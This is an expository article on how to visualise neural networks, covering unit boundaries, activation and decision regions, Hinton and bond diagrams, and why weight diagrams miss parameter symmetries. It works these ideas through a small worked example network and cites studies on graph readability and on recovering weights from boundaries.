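# Visualising the inside of neural networks: what units respond to and how they divide the input space

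## What a trained network contains and what a picture of it can show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each thing the photograph could show. These networks recognise speech, sort images and write text. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules they follow. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the right ones. The trained network consists of a fixed formula and the long list of numbers it uses.

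People have drawn pictures of networks' parameters since the 1980s. Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, gave the usual reason: a network is hard to understand because everything it has learned is stored in a large number of real-valued parameters, and a picture of them can help a person follow how inputs become outputs. How much a picture helps depends on what the viewer wants to know and which of the network's contents the picture shows.

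### Units, weights and layers

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further constant (the bias) and puts the total through an activation function. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the geometry of such networks, give the formula, which for n inputs reads

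h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are the weights, b is the bias, σ is the activation function and h is the unit's output. The total inside the brackets is the pre-activation. Increasing an input raises the pre-activation if its weight is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has no effect on the unit if the weight is zero. The bias sets how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be for the pre-activation to be positive.

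Older networks mostly used a sigmoid as the activation function, for example 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), a smooth S-shaped curve. It gives values near 0 for very negative u, one half at u = 0, and values near 1 for large u. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler function, max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Huchette and colleagues describe ReLU as the most common choice today. Large language models are an exception. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with four other recent ones and finds only one component common to all five, the activation function SiLU, u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Its curve is close to ReLU's but has no corner at zero. Several methods for drawing exact pictures of a network depend on that corner, so they apply to ReLU networks and others built from straight pieces, but only approximately to the rest.

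A network needs a nonlinear activation function. If every unit passed on its pre-activation unchanged, each output would be just one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers before the final output are called hidden layers. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the type long used for images, each unit connects only to a small patch of the previous layer, and many units use the same weights on different patches. A network's wiring, or topology, is the pattern of which units connect to which, regardless of how strong the connections are.

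### The input space and the boundary of a unit

A list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a list of three is a point in ordinary space. Longer lists are points in spaces with more dimensions, which nobody can picture. A network's input space has one dimension for each input number. The images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection are 28 pixels by 28, so each is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Every other possible grey image of that size is also a point in that space, including an enormous number that look like static.

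A first-layer unit works directly on these coordinates. Its pre-activation is zero at exactly the points where

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

With two inputs, this is the equation of a straight line. For any number of inputs, suppose p and x are two points that satisfy the equation. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias and leaves w₁(x₁ − p₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − pₙ) = 0, which means that the step from p to x is at right angles to the arrow whose components are the weights. With p fixed, all such points x form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A hyperplane is a line in a plane, a plane in three-dimensional space, and a flat set of 783 dimensions in the space of MNIST images. It extends without end and cuts the space into two halves. A ReLU unit is on in the half where the pre-activation is positive and off in the half where it is negative.

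Every unit has a dividing surface unless all its weights are zero, in which case its pre-activation equals the bias everywhere. The definition in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) excludes this case by requiring at least one nonzero weight.

A unit's boundary is the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero. The weights determine the direction the boundary faces, and the bias then determines its position. Its distance from the origin is the size of the bias divided by the length of the weight arrow. Huchette and colleagues use a unit with pre-activation 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6. At the origin this equals 0.6, so the unit is on and outputs 0.6. At (0, 1) it equals −1.3, so the unit outputs 0. The boundary passes between these points, crossing the vertical axis at 0.6/1.9, or about 0.32. The weight arrow has length 2.98, so the boundary is about 0.2 from the origin.

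For a sigmoid unit, the same hyperplane marks an output of one half, and the output changes gradually across it. Units in later layers also have flat boundaries in the space of their own inputs, but those boundaries can bend in the original input space.

### Patterns, activation regions and decision regions

The activation pattern of an input to a ReLU network is a list with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) define both terms this way in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. Within a region, each unit that is off outputs 0 and each unit that is on outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so the network's output is a single affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). The activation regions together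 make up the network's partition of the input space.

Some patterns never occur. Huchette and colleagues add two more units to the same layer as the unit above, with pre-activations −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. Three units allow eight lists of zeros and ones, but three lines can cut a plane into at most seven pieces. The missing pattern here has all three units off. The third unit is off only if x₂ is at most 5/3. In that case, the second is off only if x₁ is at least about 4.04 and the first only if x₁ is at most about 1.12, so no point turns all three off.

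Authors differ over whether inputs on a boundary belong to a region. Stargalla and colleagues count a pre-activation of exactly zero as off, which places every input in exactly one region but can produce regions with no area. In their example, a network with two inputs and six hidden units, two of the seven activation regions are half-lines. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, require every pre-activation to be strictly positive or strictly negative, so the boundaries belong to no region. They also prove that each activation region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. This is because once the pattern is fixed, every unit's condition is a linear inequality, and an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. In the example below, zero counts as off.

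Decision regions depend only on a network's output, whereas activation regions depend on what happens inside it. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually has one output per class, and the largest output decides the class. With only two classes, a single output is enough, and its sign decides the class. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that the network assigns to the same class, and its edge is the decision boundary. One class can therefore have several decision regions. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) uses "region" in this sense. Huchette and colleagues and *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) instead use "decision region" for the whole set of inputs belonging to a class, even if that set is in several pieces.

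The decision regions also depend on the rule for choosing a class. *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) mentions two rules, one that takes the class with the highest probability and one that takes any class whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, an input with class probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 belongs to no class, so a map of the decision regions has a gap there.

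### A small example network

The following network has two inputs, so its whole input space is a plane.

a = max(0, x₁)
b = max(0, x₂)
c = max(0, a + b − 1)
o = c − 0.5

Units a and b form the first hidden layer, and unit c forms the second. The output o is a weighted sum plus a bias, with no activation function. The input belongs to class 1 when o is positive and to class 0 otherwise. These numbers do not come from training; they are simple to keep the arithmetic easy.

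The short formulas omit some of the parameters. In full, a is max(0, 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 0) and b is max(0, 0·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0). Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, and the output has one weight and a bias, so the network has eleven parameters, of which seven are weights and four are biases. The weights from x₂ to a and from x₁ to b are zero. They still count as parameters because training could have given them any value, although someone drawing the network might reasonably leave those two connections out.

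For the input (2, −1), unit a has pre-activation 2 and output 2, and unit b has pre-activation −1 and output 0. Unit c adds these two outputs and subtracts 1, so its output is 1. The output o is 0.5, so the input belongs to class 1. The table gives this input and three others.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | c | o | Pattern (a, b, c) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
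| (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 1.2) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The inputs (1, 1) and (2, −1) have the same output but lie in different activation regions. At (−3, 1.2), unit c is on but the class is still 0, because c's output of 0.2 is too small to outweigh the final bias of −0.5. So knowing when c responds is not the same as knowing when the network predicts class 1.

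### Four questions about a network

A person looking at a picture of a network may want to know any of four things.

*How are the units connected?* In the example, x₁ and x₂ lead to a and b, which lead to c, which leads to the output. At the end of the 1980s, Wejchert and Tesauro at IBM designed a diagram that shows the connections and the weights together (*Neural Network Visualization*). They did so because Hinton diagrams, the grids of squares then in use, related only indirectly to the network's structure.

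*When does a unit respond?* This question concerns one unit and all possible inputs. Unit b responds whenever x₂ is positive, whatever the value of x₁. *Survey of Implementation and Visualization of Neural Networks* (Gauntt, 2009) describes plots from the late 1980s that show this kind of response. The two axes are the ranges of two inputs, and the shade of grey at each point shows the unit's activation.

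*How do the units together divide the input space?* Gauntt also mentions an early tool that drew the units' hyperplanes and animated their movement during training. Counting the regions in the partition answers only part of the question. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) point out in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that a fuller description also has to cover which activation patterns occur and how their regions fit together.

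*Which inputs get which output?* Answering this question requires no access to the inside of the network. Anyone who can run the example network could run it on ten thousand points, colour each by its class and get a good map of the decision regions without knowing that unit c exists.

The eleven numbers and the wiring determine all four answers for the example network, and the same is true of any network and its parameters. A picture usually shows only one or two of them. *Preliminary Research*, a Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) review of network-drawing programs, records what each program left out. A three-dimensional display of units and coloured lines showed the wiring, but not the weights or the activity of the units. Wejchert and Tesauro's diagram showed the weights and wiring, but not how active each unit was for a particular input.

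### The problem of size

The example network was chosen to fit on a page, which has only two dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A drawing for the much smaller MNIST images can vary two pixels and hold the other 782 fixed, but there are 306,936 possible pairs and no limit to the ways of fixing the rest. Two such drawings of the same network can look quite different and both be correct. The same problem arises inside language models. Solar Open, for example, represents each piece of text by a list of 4,096 numbers as it passes from layer to layer.

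The number of possible activation patterns also doubles with each added ReLU unit, so three units allow eight patterns and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Many of these may not occur for any input, as in the example of the three lines, but finding out which ones occur takes computation.

Wejchert and Tesauro's workstation could animate networks of up to about 30 weights in real time, and they hoped to extend their methods to "large" networks, with tens of thousands of weights. In July 2026 Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest model with downloadable weights at that time, and gives the number of parameters active at once as 104 billion. If each parameter were drawn as a square one millimetre wide, the full set would cover 2.8 square kilometres, and the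 active ones about a tenth of a square kilometre.

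## Drawing the weights and the wiring

The most direct way to draw a network is to draw a mark for each weight, sized according to the weight's value. Craven and Shavlik's 1992 survey covered two designs of this kind that were well known by the early 1990s, the Hinton diagram and the bond diagram. According to *Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005), the survey also covered trajectory diagrams, which follow the weights during training, as well as hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots, which show the input space instead of the weights.

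### Hinton diagrams

A Hinton diagram has one square for each weight. The area of the square is proportional to the absolute value of the weight, so the square for a weight of 4 has sides twice as long as those for a weight of 1, and a weight of zero leaves a gap. The colour gives the sign, white for positive and black for negative.

The diagrams that WPI reproduces from the 1992 survey have a separate panel for each unit. Each panel shows the weights from the inputs at the bottom, weights to or from hidden units in the middle, and weights to the output at the top.

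In the example network, the panel for unit a has a white square for the weight from x₁, a gap for the weight from x₂, and above them a white square for the weight to c. Unit b's panel is the same, but with the square and the gap at the bottom swapped. The panel for c has two white squares for the weights from a and b, and one above them for the weight to the output. The output's panel has one white square, for the weight from c. All eight squares are the same size. They represent only five nonzero weights, because a weight between two units with panels appears in both panels. If the biases also get squares, c's panel gains a black square of the same size, and the output's panel gains a black square with half that area.

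The squares can also go into a single grid, with a column for each sender and a row for each receiver:

| To / from | x₁ | x₂ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | □ | · | | | |
| b | · | □ | | | |
| c | | | □ | □ | |
| o | | | | | □ |

The dots mark the two connections whose weight is zero, and the blank cells mark pairs of units with no connection. An ordinary Hinton diagram leaves both kinds of cell blank, so a reader cannot tell them apart.

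### Bond diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro started from the layout of the network instead. In a bond diagram, each unit is a disc in its place in the network. The disc's area is proportional to the unit's threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. Triangles point from each disc towards the units it feeds, and each triangle's length is proportional to the size of the weight. Red means positive and blue means negative. The triangles can also show how fast each weight is changing, which is useful during training.

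The bond diagram of the example network has five red triangles of equal length, pointing from x₁ to a, x₂ to b, a to c, b to c, and c to the output. Unit c has a threshold of 1 and the output has a threshold of 0.5, so c's disc has twice the area of the output's. Units a and b have thresholds of zero, so their discs would be invisible if a program followed the rule exactly. The program therefore needs a minimum disc size or an outline for such units.

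The diagram clearly shows that each input has its own path to c. It is harder to see that c turns on when a + b exceeds 1, because the two weights are drawn as lengths but the threshold is drawn as an area. WPI also criticises the different shapes for making biases difficult to compare with weights. QwikNet, another program in WPI's review, draws each bias as a link from an extra triangular node. This puts biases and weights on the same scale but adds more lines to the picture.

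Area is also a poor way to show a number. Cleveland and McGill, in *An experiment in graphical perception*, had 127 people judge the sizes of lines, angles, circles and other shapes as percentages of a reference shape. People judged positions most accurately, then lengths, then angles and slopes, and then areas. Their errors with areas grew during the session, and were larger when the shape was 19.5 cm from the reference than when it was 13 cm away or less. Technical training made no difference. The experiment used circles and irregular blobs, not squares, but the result probably applies to Hinton diagrams too. Readers can easily spot the large weights in a Hinton diagram, but have more trouble judging how much larger one weight is than another, especially if the squares are in panels far apart.

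### Does a Hinton diagram hide the wiring?

WPI's main criticism of Hinton diagrams is that they do not depict the network's topology, but Tzeng and Ma describe the Hinton diagram as a matrix that represents the topology. The grid above shows how both can be right. It contains the path from x₁ to the output, which runs through a and c to o. To find that path, a reader looks down the x₁ column to a square in row a, then down the a column to a square in row c, then down the c column to a square in row o. All the information is there, but at each step the reader has to find the row's name again among the columns. In the bond diagram, the reader can trace the same path by following three triangles.

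Graph-drawing researchers have compared how easily people can read matrix and node-link drawings. A graph here is a set of nodes with links between some of them. A matrix drawing has a marked cell for each link, and a node-link drawing has dots joined by lines. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, tested both on seven tasks. The tasks, as listed in Fekete (2014), *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, were estimating the number of nodes, estimating the number of links, and finding the most connected node, a node with a given name, a link between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path. Matrices worked better on most of the tasks for graphs of more than twenty nodes. Path finding was the only task on which node-link drawings were consistently better. Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in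 *Matrices or node-link diagrams*, ran similar experiments with models of engineering products, and their results confirmed earlier comparisons.

Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, tested 557 people on a graph of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links between ingredients that recipes often combine. In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, they added a graph of 332 US airports with 2,126 links, which brought the total to 864 people. Both graphs were larger than those in the earlier experiments, which had 20 to 100 nodes in Ghoniem and colleagues' experiment and 8 to 50 in Keller and colleagues'. They were also sparser, with only 3% to 4% of all possible links.

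On these sparse graphs, node-link drawings did better than Ghoniem and colleagues' results would suggest. People using them were more accurate at judging which of two nodes had more links, whether two nodes were linked, and how long the shortest path between them was. People using matrices were better at finding common neighbours and counting clusters. Matrix users may have had difficulty partly because a cell can be far from its labels. When asked to select all the neighbours of a node, they were 79% accurate in one case, where the node was near the top of the matrix, and 50% accurate in another, where it was at the bottom.

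*Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) includes a layout that looks very much like two neighbouring layers of a neural network. It lists all the nodes in two columns and joins senders on the left to receivers on the right. The researchers tested 150 people, each using only one kind of drawing. The table gives the average accuracy.

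| Task | Nodes | Matrix | Two columns | Node-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a graph to others of its type | 500 | 92% | 86% | 54% |
| Count the clusters | 500 | 77% | 66% | 81% |
| Say which of two graphs has more links | 500 | 90% | 76% | 88% |
| Say whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links | 50 | 80% | 81% | 72% |

The small differences between matrices and node-link drawings in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The two-column layout did especially badly in the third task when the graphs were dense, because so many lines crowded the space between the columns. The fourth task used only 50 nodes because it was unrealistic with 500 unless people could interact with the picture.

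Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations* that comparisons of this kind do not all agree. These comparisons also differ from the problem of reading a neural network. A fully connected network has a path from every input to every output, so readers need a picture to see which paths have large weights, not to find a path. The closest evidence is a study by Alper and colleagues on comparing graphs with weighted links, which also favoured matrices, according to Okoe and colleagues. Together with the results on dense graphs, this suggests that a grid works better for a fully connected layer of more than about twenty units. A node-link drawing is better for a network that is small or has few connections.

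The patterns visible in a grid also depend on the order of its rows and columns. Ghoniem and colleagues put the nodes in alphabetical order, while the later studies sorted them to bring out clusters. The hidden units of a neural network have no natural order, because swapping two of them, along with all their weights, changes the Hinton diagram but not the function the network computes. Fekete notes that a table with n rows and m columns has n! × m! possible arrangements, and that there is no agreed measure of which is best. Ten inputs and ten units give about 13 trillion.

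### Watching a network learn

Wejchert and Tesauro used bond diagrams to watch small networks learn simple functions of inputs that were either on or off. One network learned the majority function, whose output is 1 only if more than half the inputs are on. In the final diagram, all the weights were positive and nearly equal, which fits a function that counts every input equally. The output unit had a large disc, which also fits, since a large threshold has to offset the combined weights.

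Another network had six inputs, two hidden units and one output, and its task was to recognise symmetrical patterns. In a symmetrical pattern, the first input matches the sixth, the second matches the fifth and the third matches the fourth. Wejchert and Tesauro began with an easier version in which the three pairs either all matched or all mismatched. The bond diagram showed that the network used only one pair of inputs, which was enough because the other two pairs always matched or mismatched along with it.

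In the full version, the network had to tell symmetrical patterns from all the others. This time it used all three pairs, with the largest weights on the outer pair and progressively smaller ones on the other two. This order depended on the random weights at the start of training.

A made-up set of weights shows why the strengths should differ. Suppose a hidden unit has the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. If the two inputs in a pair match, their contributions cancel, so a symmetrical pattern gives a sum of zero. A mismatch adds or subtracts 4, 2 or 1, depending on the pair, and no combination of these adds up to zero. If the weights were 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, mismatches in two pairs could cancel each other, giving the same sum of zero as a symmetrical pattern.

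The network still needs two hidden units to recognise a sum of zero. They can have opposite weights, so that one turns on for positive sums, the other for negative sums, and both stay off at zero. Or they can have the same weights but thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, so that only a sum of zero turns on exactly one of them.

The animated diagrams also showed that the signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early in training, and their relative sizes changed later.

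Wejchert and Tesauro designed the trajectory diagram to show a whole training run in one picture. Each of a unit's weights is an arrow from a common centre, with its own fixed direction and a length that depends on the weight. The arrows add up to a single point, which moves as the weights change and leaves a trail whose colour shows the network's error.

Reducing six weights to a point in a plane loses information, so quite different sets of weights can give the same point. If the arrows are evenly spaced, for example, equal weights cancel out. A unit that had learned the majority function would then be close to the centre however large its weights were, almost where a unit that had learned nothing would be.

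The diagram was more useful for the symmetry network. When training succeeded, the trails of the two hidden units either matched or went in opposite directions, which fits the two solutions described above. When training failed, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other turned in a different direction early on. Some of the second unit's weights had the wrong signs, and the training algorithm could not correct them. A bond diagram of the final weights could have shown the wrong signs, but not when the problem began. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested that starting the units in the right directions might improve learning, but they did not test this or say how many failed runs they had looked at.

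### What happens in larger networks

The symmetry network has only 14 weights if the inputs connect only to the hidden units. Faster computers soon removed the 30-weight limit on real-time animation but did not reduce the clutter.

WPI's own prototype drew the units in a circle, with a coloured line for each connection and a brighter line for a larger weight. It was for Hopfield networks, in which every unit connects to every other. WPI drew examples with 15, 30 and 60 units to show how badly the method scaled. The number of pairs to join within the circle rises from 105 with 15 units to 435 with 30 and 1,770 with 60.

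Other ways of showing weights have similar trouble. WPI points out that the triangles for large weights in a bond diagram take up a lot of space. EasyNN, the program WPI rates highest, uses thicker lines for larger weights, but lines that are too thick cover each other. EasyNN also has small bar charts inside the units to show their activity for a particular input, and these are illegible if the units are too small.

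A Hinton diagram has no crossing lines, but it needs room for every weight. A layer that connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 100 hidden units has 78,400 weights. With cells two millimetres wide, the grid would be more than a metre and a half long and 20 centimetres high.

*NVIS* (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, 2001) presented an interactive program that offered a compact matrix as well as a drawing of the network. Its example was a network trained to find the parity of a four-bit number (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). Tzeng and Ma acknowledged that NVIS could handle larger networks than earlier tools, but said its pictures became too complex to understand when there were many weights.

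Their second objection, which also applies to small networks, was that a large weight may not be important, because a small weight in the next layer can cancel its effect. In the example network, if we multiply the weight from x₁ to a by 10 and divide the weight from a to c by 10, a's output becomes ten times as large for every input, but c receives exactly what it did before, so the network computes the same function. In the Hinton diagram, however, one square now has ten times its old area and another has a tenth.

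### Drawing something other than the raw weights

Tzeng and Ma solved this by drawing influence instead of weights. For a single data point, the width of the line from an input to a hidden unit depends on the product of the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from there to the output. In the altered example, the product of the weights from x₁ to a and from a to c would still be 1, so the change would not affect the line's width.

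The user could also choose which input to look at, and the picture changed with the input, unlike a diagram of the weights. Tzeng and Ma trained a network to pick out brain tissue in a head scan. The picture showed that the network relied mainly on position and brightness for a point outside the brain, but for a point inside it used nearly everything except the gradient, which measures how sharply the brightness changes.

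For a whole set of inputs, they used a different calculation, adapted from earlier work by Garson. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from there to the output, the relative contribution of input i is

rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼvⱼ| + |w₂ⱼvⱼ| + … + |wₘⱼvⱼ|)

The weight vⱼ is in every term of this formula, so it cancels, and rᵢⱼ depends only on the weights into the hidden unit. If those weights are 3 and 1, the contributions are three quarters and one quarter, even if the hidden unit has almost no effect on the output. Line widths based on this formula therefore do not solve the problem that Tzeng and Ma raised.

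They separately measured each hidden unit's importance by its activity when the network received the average of the selected inputs, and this measure did prove useful. In a network trained to find boundaries in the scan, they removed the four hidden units that looked least important. This reduced the computation needed to run the network by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%.

Later tools mix different kinds of drawing. TNNVis, described in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics* by Nie, Healey and colleagues, combines node-link diagrams with a matrix to show networks that process text. For large networks, common tools such as Netron and TensorBoard draw a box for each layer or operation, rather than for each unit, and lines for the data that pass between them. TensorBoard can also plot a histogram of a layer's weights, which shows how many are large or small but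 not which units they connect. Drawing every connection is still practical for a sparse network, in which most weights are zero, so few lines remain.

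## Why weight diagrams do not show how units divide the input space

The example network can be changed so that its weight diagram looks very different while its partition of the input space stays the same. Other changes alter the partition completely but leave the diagram almost the same.

### Two changes to the example network

The previous section multiplied the weight into unit a by 10 and divided the weight out of it by 10. This preserves the partition as well as the function. (A nonzero bias would also need multiplying by 10, but a's bias is zero.) The boundary of a was the line x₁ = 0 and is now 10x₁ = 0, which is the same line. Unit c receives the same number from a as before, so its boundary does not move either. All seven activation regions keep their shapes and patterns, although two squares in the Hinton diagram have changed size.

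If c's bias in the original network changes from −1 to +1 and the other ten parameters stay the same, one square in the Hinton diagram turns from black to white without changing size. The diagram does not change if it leaves out biases.

The outputs of a and b are never negative, so c's pre-activation, now a + b + 1, is at least 1 for every input. Unit c is always on and no longer has a boundary. The boundaries of a and b cut the plane into four regions instead of seven. The output o is never less than 0.5, so the network assigns every input to class 1 and no longer has a decision boundary.

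### Why the diagram and the partition come apart

The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders, all with the same function and the same boundaries. For 100 units that is about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) points out that the counts for separate layers multiply. This matters most when comparing two networks. The paper notes that separately trained networks often arrive at reordered copies of one solution. The Hinton diagrams of two such networks could look unrelated.

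Rescaling unit a leaves the function unchanged because max(0, ku) equals k·max(0, u) for any positive k. Sigmoid units do not have this property. Neither do tanh units, which use a similar S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, but they have a different symmetry. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights then restores the function. In a Hinton diagram, all of that unit's black squares would become white and its white squares black.

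The distance from the origin to a first-layer unit's boundary is the size of the bias divided by the length of the weight vector. This ratio is hard to judge by eye because it depends on all the weights together. Suppose a unit has 784 inputs and every weight is 0.1. The weight vector has length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so a bias of −2.8 puts the boundary at a distance of 1. The square for the bias has 28 times the area of each weight's square, but the boundary is not especially far away.

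The two white squares for the weights into c and the black square for its bias describe the line a + b = 1. The axes of that line are the outputs of a and b, not the inputs x₁ and x₂. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for translating such a line back to the input space. Within each region formed by the earlier layers, those layers compute a single affine function, so the unit's pre-activation there is also an affine function of the inputs. For c, the resulting boundary has three pieces.

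| Unit a | Unit b | Pre-activation of c | Boundary of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | the slanted segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ − 1 | a vertical half-line down from (1, 0) |
| off | on | x₂ − 1 | a horizontal half-line left from (0, 1) |
| off | off | −1 | none |

c's own panel does not show where these bends are, because they depend on a and b. If the weight from x₁ to a were −1 instead of 1, c's boundary would flip from left to right, but none of c's squares would change.

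*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes another freedom in the first layer, whose weights can change in any direction in which the data never vary. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every input the example network receives. Then the weights of a could be 5 and −4 instead of 1 and 0, because 5x₁ − 4x₂ would still equal x₁. The diagram would show two large squares of opposite colours instead of one small white one. Unlike reordering and rescaling, this change moves a's boundary, but a's output stays the same for every input that occurs. Similarly, if a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the training data have no effect on its weights. Those weights may keep their random starting values, and the diagram shows them as prominently as the rest.

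The size of a weight also depends on its input's unit of measurement. Tzeng and Ma point out that an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence as an input with large values. If x₁ is a length converted from millimetres to metres, its weights must become a thousand times larger to keep the network's outputs the same.

### Are reordering and rescaling the only symmetries?

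Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one output, at least two inputs, at least two units in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose parameters are shared by every "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling units. Almost all networks are general. The term excludes degenerate cases, such as networks with zero weights or units that exactly cancel each other. Any transformation that preserves every network's function must preserve the constructed network's function, so it can only reorder and rescale units.

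Phuong and Lampert's proof uses the folds in the network's output, the places where its slope changes. In the networks they constructed, every hidden layer has at least one unit on for any input, so each unit's boundary appears as a fold. A first-layer fold is a flat hyperplane, but a later unit can also produce one. To tell the two cases apart, Phuong and Lampert built the network so that each first-layer fold starts a chain in which a second-layer fold bends at it, a third-layer fold bends at that one, and so on. A fold from the last hidden layer cannot start such a chain because no later fold depends on it.

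Grillo and Montúfar (2026) showed in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the limits on width were unnecessary. They proved that whenever the input and all hidden layers are at least two units wide, an open set of parameter settings has no other symmetries. (In an open set, every setting can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.) Deng and colleagues proved that in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries that apply across the whole parameter space. Their theorem covers quasianalytic transformations, which are so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere.

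An individual network can still have more symmetries than these. In the altered example network, c is always on, so the output is a + b plus c's bias plus the output bias, and only the sum of the two biases matters. The function is the same whether they are 1 and −0.5 or 100 and −99.5, but the second pair would produce two enormous squares in the Hinton diagram.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which such extra symmetries arise:

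- A unit may be off for every input, so small changes to its weights have no effect. If the weights from a and b to c were both −1, c's pre-activation would be −a − b − 1, which is always negative. Ten of the network's eleven parameters could then change slightly without affecting the output.
- Two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first unit passes on zero or the second outputs zero whatever it receives.
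- A later unit may be off across several regions that earlier units had separated, which can erase the effect of the earlier parameters.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subset of the space available to them. The boundary of a unit in the next layer can then rotate around its intersection with that subset without changing the function.

To find out how common extra symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues estimated how many independent ways small parameter changes could alter a network's function. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves the function unchanged, which removes one of these ways per unit, so the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The example network reaches its maximum, which is eight. If rescaling sets the weights from a to c, b to c and c to the output to 1, the eight remaining parameters are the incoming weights and biases of a and b and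 the biases of c and the output.

They drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each architecture. With three hidden layers, 25% of networks of width 5 reached the maximum, as did 48% of those of width 10 and 66% of those of width 15. With five hidden layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. In these tests, the input was as wide as the hidden layers. When the input width stayed at 5, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share. These figures are for untrained networks and may be too low, because the method can miss some of the ways a function can change. But they suggest that in deep, narrow networks, some weights are normally free to vary in ways that a diagram cannot show.

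### Recovering the weights from the boundaries

The parameters and wiring determine the partition, so a weight diagram does not lack the necessary information. Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that the weights can often be recovered from the boundaries, too.

Someone with a drawing of the example network's seven regions, but not its parameters, can work out which layer each boundary belongs to. Two of the boundaries are complete straight lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the third bends where it crosses them. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The straight lines therefore belong to the first layer, and the bent one to the second.

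The line x₁ = 0 determines a's weights and bias up to a common factor, but not which side of the line turns a on. The bend in c's boundary at that line shows which side it is. To the left of the line, c's boundary is horizontal, so x₁ has no effect on c there, and a must be off. By the same reasoning, b is off below x₂ = 0. Where both are on, c's boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1. If a and b each have a weight of 1 from their own input, then c's weights from a and b are equal, and its bias is the same size with the opposite sign. Changes in the network's output then show which side of c's boundary turns it on.

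Rolnick and Körding did not need a drawing to start from. Their algorithm only needs to run the network on inputs of its choice, in these steps:

1. It runs the network at points along long, randomly placed line segments and narrows down the places where the output's slope changes. Each of these is a point on some unit's boundary.
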